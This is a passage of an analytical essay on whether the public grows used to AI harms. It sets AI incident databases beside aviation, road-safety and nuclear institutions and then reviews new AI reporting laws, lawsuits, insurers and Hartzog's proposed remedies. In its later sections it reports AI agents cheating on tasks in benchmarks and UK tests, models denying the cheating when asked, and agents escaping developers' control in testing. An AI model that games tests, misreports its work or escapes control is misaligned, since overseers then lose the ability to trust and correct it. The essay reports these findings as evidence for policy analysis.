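| Articles per incident in the database | 10 | 20 |
| Articles per incident that happened | 2 | 1 |

Press interest has halved, yet anyone using the database would conclude that it had doubled. The number of recorded incidents has also fallen by three-quarters, which a company could present as progress on safety. The bias can also work in the other direction. If AI becomes a fashionable subject, reporters will write up minor faults they once ignored, and both the harm and the number of articles will seem to grow.

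To avoid this, researchers need a count of harm that doesn't depend on journalists. For example, robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, so researchers could count the articles about crashes of similar severity in each year. There is no such register for deepfakes or false medical answers.

The collections are more useful for showing what kinds of response get into the news. Popchanovska and colleagues could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. Between 77% and 81% of these, depending on the collection, included at least one restriction, legal action, financial measure or denial. But a company's denial counts the same as a lawsuit, and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the announced responses.

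Court records depend less on the press. *Visible to the Court* (2026) reports that American federal court opinions concerning AI have more than doubled since 2023, which does not suggest that objections are fading. But the share of American adults who use ChatGPT has also more than doubled, so the number of opinions per user may not have changed much. The harms that reach the courts also differ from those in the incident databases, because people can sue only over something the law already recognises as a wrong.

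### Direction and strength of the signs

| Sign | Direction | Strength as evidence about habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical disclaimers almost vanished | Towards, among companies | Weak, because nobody measured how users reacted and better models explain part of it |
| Judges fine a smaller share of people who file invented citations | Towards, among courts | Weak, because overloaded judges would produce the same figures |
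| Companies accept known weaknesses in AI agents | Towards, but inside firms | Weak for the public, and plausible but uncounted for firms |
| Bans, investigations and lawsuits over Grok's images | Against | Moderate, because the harm was already familiar but unusually visible |
| Lawsuits against Character.AI | Against | Moderate for the lawsuits, weak for the bankruptcy |
| Response to the Hugging Face break-in | Against | Weak, because nobody had had time to get used to such events |
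| Milder consequences for robotaxi companies after fatal crashes | Unclear | Weak, because the later cars were less to blame |
| Press coverage per AI incident | Unknown | None until someone counts incidents independently of the press |

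## Institutions that keep harms from becoming routine

Journalists decide which AI incidents get into the databases, but the law requires a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to investigate every civil plane crash in the United States, even if no reporter is interested. Institutions like the NTSB might explain why some harms keep provoking a reaction while others become ordinary.

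Four features seem likely to help. A *fixed baseline*, such as a target of zero deaths, guards against drifting standards because it stays the same when conditions get worse. A *duty to count and investigate* obliges someone to record each case even if nobody is upset about it, which keeps a harm visible after newspapers stop covering it. People have *standing to complain* when a court or an official has to hear them, and this gives those who are resigned to a harm a reason to try again. Finally, somebody needs the *power to stop or charge the firm*, so that it is expensive for the firm to wait for protests to end.

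Successful institutions are a biased sample, because few people write histories of the ones that achieved nothing. The most informative cases are those where one of the features was missing or arrived late.

### Air crashes

The NTSB publishes its view of what caused a crash and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The FAA has that power and can ground an aircraft. Because the two are separate, investigators can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Congress also barred lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions in suits for damages. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days usually avoids a penalty. Officials can learn of a danger from these reports, roughly 100,000 a year, before it kills anyone.

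An airline passenger's risk of dying, per boarding, fell from 1 in 350,000 worldwide in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024). Better engines, simulators and navigation explain much of this 39-fold improvement, but crash investigations influenced which improvements airlines had to adopt. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA required alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The crash also led to a confidential reporting system.

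Airlines also have their own reasons to prevent crashes, which kill their customers and crews and frighten away other passengers. A company whose product hurts bystanders has less to lose. The public's strong reaction to crashes may be partly due to their rarity, since Levari's experiments suggest that people notice the remaining cases more as a problem shrinks.

Even this system can come to tolerate a known danger. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA had the power to ground the plane but used it only after the second crash, and later than China and Europe did.

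### The American law of 1966

Americans had been counting road deaths since the early 1900s, but for decades the count led to little regulation of vehicles. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes more survivable and chose not to. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. In September 1966, President Johnson signed a law that gave the government more power over manufacturers. Federal officials could now set safety standards for every new car, and manufacturers had to notify owners of defects.

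By the federal count, traffic deaths per 100 million miles rose from about 5.1 in 1960 to 5.5 in 1966, then fell to 3.35 by 1975. The law was not the only cause. Total deaths fell by 16% in 1974, when an oil shortage kept people at home and Congress lowered the speed limit to 55 miles per hour.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that auto safety standards had saved no lives on balance, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Later evidence is much more favorable to the standards. Charles Kahane (2015), a statistician at NHTSA, estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts and collapsible steering columns saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these, though they had little effect until states began requiring people to wear them in the 1980s.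 His total also includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it.

Since 1975 a national register has recorded every death that occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. NHTSA can therefore report that a crash killed a pedestrian every 74 minutes on average in 2024. Without the register, few people would know that pedestrian deaths had risen since 2009. But even with this data and ample power to act, NHTSA has not adopted the hood standard it proposed in 2024 and wants to delay the braking rule, which suggests that regulators can still be slow without outside pressure.

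### Parents who organised

In May 1980 a drunk driver on bail for another drunk-driving offence killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California. Her mother, Candace Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year. Drunk driving was a familiar harm by then, and courts often treated it leniently. MADD's members told legislators about the children they had lost and watched in court how judges sentenced drivers. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied.

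NHTSA estimates that crashes involving a driver over today's alcohol limit killed 21,113 people in 1982 and 12,429 in 2023, a fall of 41%. Other road deaths rose by 25% over the same period, from 22,832 to 28,472. Safer cars and better hospitals should have reduced both kinds of death, so something specific to alcohol must explain the difference. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) may not account for all of it, since Americans also drank about a fifth less per person by the late 1990s than in 1980, and nearly all of the decline in drunk driving's share of deaths had happened by then.

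Mothers Against Drunk Driving had no official power, but it got legislators to act. Its success is strong evidence that a harm can stop seeming normal even after people have got used to it.

Dutch parents began a similar campaign in 1972. Vic Langenhoff, a journalist whose six-year-old daughter had died cycling to school, published an article headed "Stop de kindermoord" ("Stop the child murder"), which became the movement's name. Traffic had killed more than 400 Dutch children in 1971. Supporters closed streets so children could play there and lobbied ministers for cycle paths. In 1976 the government gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where drivers must go at walking pace.

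Between 1972 and 2024, road deaths fell by 79% in both the Netherlands, from 3,264 to 675, and Great Britain, from 7,763 to about 1,600. Great Britain had no comparable campaign, and both countries introduced seat-belt laws and got safer cars and better hospitals, so the national totals are weak evidence that the Dutch campaign reduced deaths.

British and Dutch children became safer in different ways. In *One False Move* (1990), Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg found that 80% of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9% in 1990. British children were safer partly because their parents kept them off the street, as had happened in America in the 1920s. Many Dutch children still cycle to school on their own. The Dutch protest movement's best claim to success is that it helped keep the streets usable for them, though the country is flat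 and cycling was already common there before the protests.

### Vision Zero

In 1997, Sweden's parliament set a long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. Under this policy, called Vision Zero, the people who design roads and vehicles share responsibility for crashes, because drivers will always make mistakes. The goal of zero is a fixed baseline, so 200 deaths a year would still miss it even if the public got used to them.

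Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to about 210 in 2024. But they had fallen even faster before the Vision Zero policy, by 40% between 1989 and 1997. Over the next ten years they fell by only 13%, to 471, far above Sweden's interim goal of fewer than 270 deaths in 2007. They then dropped to 266 by 2010, helped by a recession, speed cameras and safer cars. The official count also left out suicides from 2010, which lowered it slightly.

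There is better evidence for one measure that engineers adopted to pursue the goal of zero road deaths. They put cable barriers down the middle of ordinary main roads to prevent head-on collisions, and deaths on those roads fell by about three-quarters. Los Angeles adopted the same goal in 2015, with a deadline of 2025, but built far less. Its road deaths rose from 186 in 2015 to about 300 in 2024. A fixed goal doesn't achieve much unless somebody has the money and authority to pursue it.

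Every success had a count of the harm and somebody with the power to act on it, so those two features look close to necessary. Sweden succeeded without a mass movement of victims' families, and the American law of 1966 without a fixed baseline. Complaints from people with standing seem to matter most where officials have power and aren't using it.

### The cost of refusing nuclear power

Keeping people alarmed about a harm isn't always good. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that coal replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They judged that this harm far exceeded even the largest estimates of the benefits of lower accident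 risk and less nuclear waste. In the version published in 2022, they put the phase-out's yearly cost at €3 billion to €8 billion, mostly from these deaths.

The policy Germany's government actually chose exposed people to smoke, even if it should have closed coal plants first or built wind farms faster, as a defender of the closures could reasonably argue. A defender could also reasonably argue that nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a rare disaster.

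Nuclear power had all four features, with strict radiation limits, compulsory reporting, organised opponents and regulators who could close a plant. Deaths from coal smoke were much harder to react to, since no doctor can say which power station caused a particular heart attack, and Germans had lived with coal for generations. By keeping one harm from becoming routine, an institution can therefore increase another that already is. To avoid this, it would have to count the harm from refusing a technology as well as the harm from allowing it.

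### Reporting duties for AI

The closest AI law yet comes to crash investigators is a duty to report serious incidents. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A separate reporting duty for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for such uses until as late as December 2027.

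California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New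 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois's law also starts in 2027.

These American laws mostly cover disasters. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it injures or kills someone. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would not obviously qualify, and neither would a fake nude picture or a wrong answer about medicine. Yet people are most likely to get used to harms that are small and frequent. Aviation officials collect reports of near misses because minor failures are common enough to learn from, and AI officials should do the same.

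The public won't see most of what developers report. New York and California exempt the reports from their public records laws, though California will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. A firm that fears headlines will report as little as it can, which is a good argument for some secrecy. In aviation, pilots also report in confidence, but the NTSB publishes full accounts of accidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials spot patterns, but it wouldn't inform the public.

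### Insurers, lawsuits and public tests

Insurers can restrain a firm without any new law. They track claims because they have to pay them, and they can charge careless customers more. But some have sought the option of not covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

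When an insurer excludes a harm from coverage, the firm has to pay for that harm itself, which should make it more careful. But the firm doesn't learn how dangerous the insurer thinks its product is, as it would from a high premium. It learns only that the insurer didn't want to estimate the risk. A small firm may also be unable to pay, leaving its victims with nothing.

California's suit against OpenAI shows why counting incidents shouldn't be left to companies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with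 blog posts and redacted messages. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing them.

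The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If a court counted all 39 million California residents as people OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe about $97 billion. The judge who ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in October started from a similar count.

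On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, they object to companies treating unsafe products "as inevitable", according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. This matters because California law lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair competition only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can be enough. Even if the nonprofits meet that requirement, a judge would be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research over harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

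Public tests offer something closer to a fixed baseline. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks, and promised to publish every result. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, with rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which should keep the scores comparable for longer. However, the tracker counts misbehaviour in tests, not people harmed, and a customer who looks only at the ranking may be satisfied with the least bad model. Governments can publish such measurements too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on hacking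 tasks and most did not admit it when asked.

Three proposals in Congress would add the missing power, though none has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

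| Institution | Fixed baseline | Duty to count and investigate | Standing to complain | Power to stop or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Partly, since a voluntary code supplies much of the detail | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, to national authorities | Yes |
| SB 53 (in force) | No, because each developer writes its own safety framework | Yes, mostly for disasters | Protection for employees who speak up, but no public right to sue | Fines up to $1 million |
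| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, for the same reason | Yes, mostly for disasters | No public right to sue | Fines up to $3 million |
| Insurers' exclusions | No | Only of claims | Only for policyholders | Can refuse cover |
| California's suit | Existing law | One investigation | The state acts for the public | Only if it wins |
| Nonprofits' suit | Existing law | No | Claimed, but undecided | Only if they win |
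| Gray Swan's tracker | Yes, while the tests stay the same | Counts test results, voluntarily | No | No |
| Three bills in Congress | Depends on the regulator's tests | Yes | Strongest in the SAFE AI Act | Yes, if one passes |

### How these institutions weaken

Delay is the easiest way to weaken a rule, because nobody has to argue against its purpose. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Some delay is justified, since hasty rules can be bad. But as Collingridge warned, if products spread in the meantime, legislators will face a public that depends on those products. The federal government has also opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, although none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

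A legislature can also leave a law in place but remove the people who carry it out. In 1972 Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency responsible for controlling noise. Ten years later it stopped funding the agency's noise office, but it never repealed the law. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to this because developers release models so often. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

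Settlements pay victims sooner and spare them a trial, but they can hide evidence that would warn other people. For years General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. It settled some families' claims on confidential terms before it began recalling the cars in February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The national register had recorded fatal crashes involving these cars, but it could not show that the crashes had the same cause. The social media trials of March 2026 made Meta's documents public, but the settlements that followed kept later juries from hearing the evidence.

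Standards also drift when the law measures a firm against its competitors. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their owner argued that most tugs did not carry radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. American courts have mostly followed him, except in medicine.

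The new AI laws partly return to using industry custom as the standard, since they require each developer to publish a safety framework and then follow it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to relax them only after checking that overall risk wouldn't rise much, and to announce the change publicly. Even so, if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. This would be a ratchet like the one in privacy law, except that the standard would fall with competitors' behaviour rather than with the public's expectations.

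### Hartzog's remedies

Hartzog thinks transparency and consent are too weak to protect a public that has got used to a practice. When disclosure doesn't move a desensitised public to act, he thinks it only helps to justify the practice. He proposes four kinds of rule instead.

*Duties* would oblige companies to be loyal to the people whose data they hold and to take reasonable care not to hurt anyone, whatever those people had agreed to. *Design rules* would make a company responsible for building a tool that makes wrongdoing easy, so it could not blame everything on the user. *Defaults* would reverse the burden of proof, for instance by requiring companies to get a licence before selling a risky system. *Data dead ends* would ban collecting certain data or building certain systems. He agrees with three advocacy groups that the bans should cover emotion recognition, predictive policing,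 social scoring, face recognition in public places and fully automated hiring and firing.

Bans are the best remedy for habituation. A judge can apply a ban without asking what people now expect, so it keeps working after they have stopped objecting. Duties are more vulnerable to habituation, because a court has to decide what counts as reasonable care and may look at what other companies do. Licences depend on officials whom industry can lobby or outlast. Hartzog also wants individuals to be able to sue.

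His list does not include a duty to count harms. He has good reason to distrust disclosure on its own, since NHTSA has not acted quickly to protect pedestrians despite having a register of road deaths. But MADD would have found it harder to persuade Congress without figures, and lawmakers need them to know whether a ban is working and when it is no longer necessary.

One objection to these rules is that they would keep useful products off the market. Hartzog concedes that licensing has drawbacks and that his essay says little about AI's benefits. How serious the problem is depends on how many safe products a licence delays for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose a licence delays nine good products by a year, each worth $100 million a year to its users, and keeps one harmful product from being sold. The delay costs $900 million, so the licence is worthwhile only if the harmful product would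 have done more than $900 million of damage before someone withdrew it. This is more likely when the damage is slow, hidden or hard to undo, which is also when Thierer's trial and error works worst.

Bans raise the same problem in a stronger form, because they also block uses that nobody has thought of yet. Hartzog's claim that there is "no world in which humanity will be better off" with the tools on his list is hard to defend for every use of them. A ban on face recognition in public places would stop a stalker from identifying a woman on a train, but it would also stop a blind man from learning which of his friends had walked into a café. Lawmakers could allow the blind man's use by limiting it to people who had agreed to be recognised.

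The EU has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. Such exceptions allow some useful applications, but companies can interpret them too broadly. An employer who wants to monitor his staff's moods can say he is doing it for their safety, and a regulator will have to decide whether to believe him.
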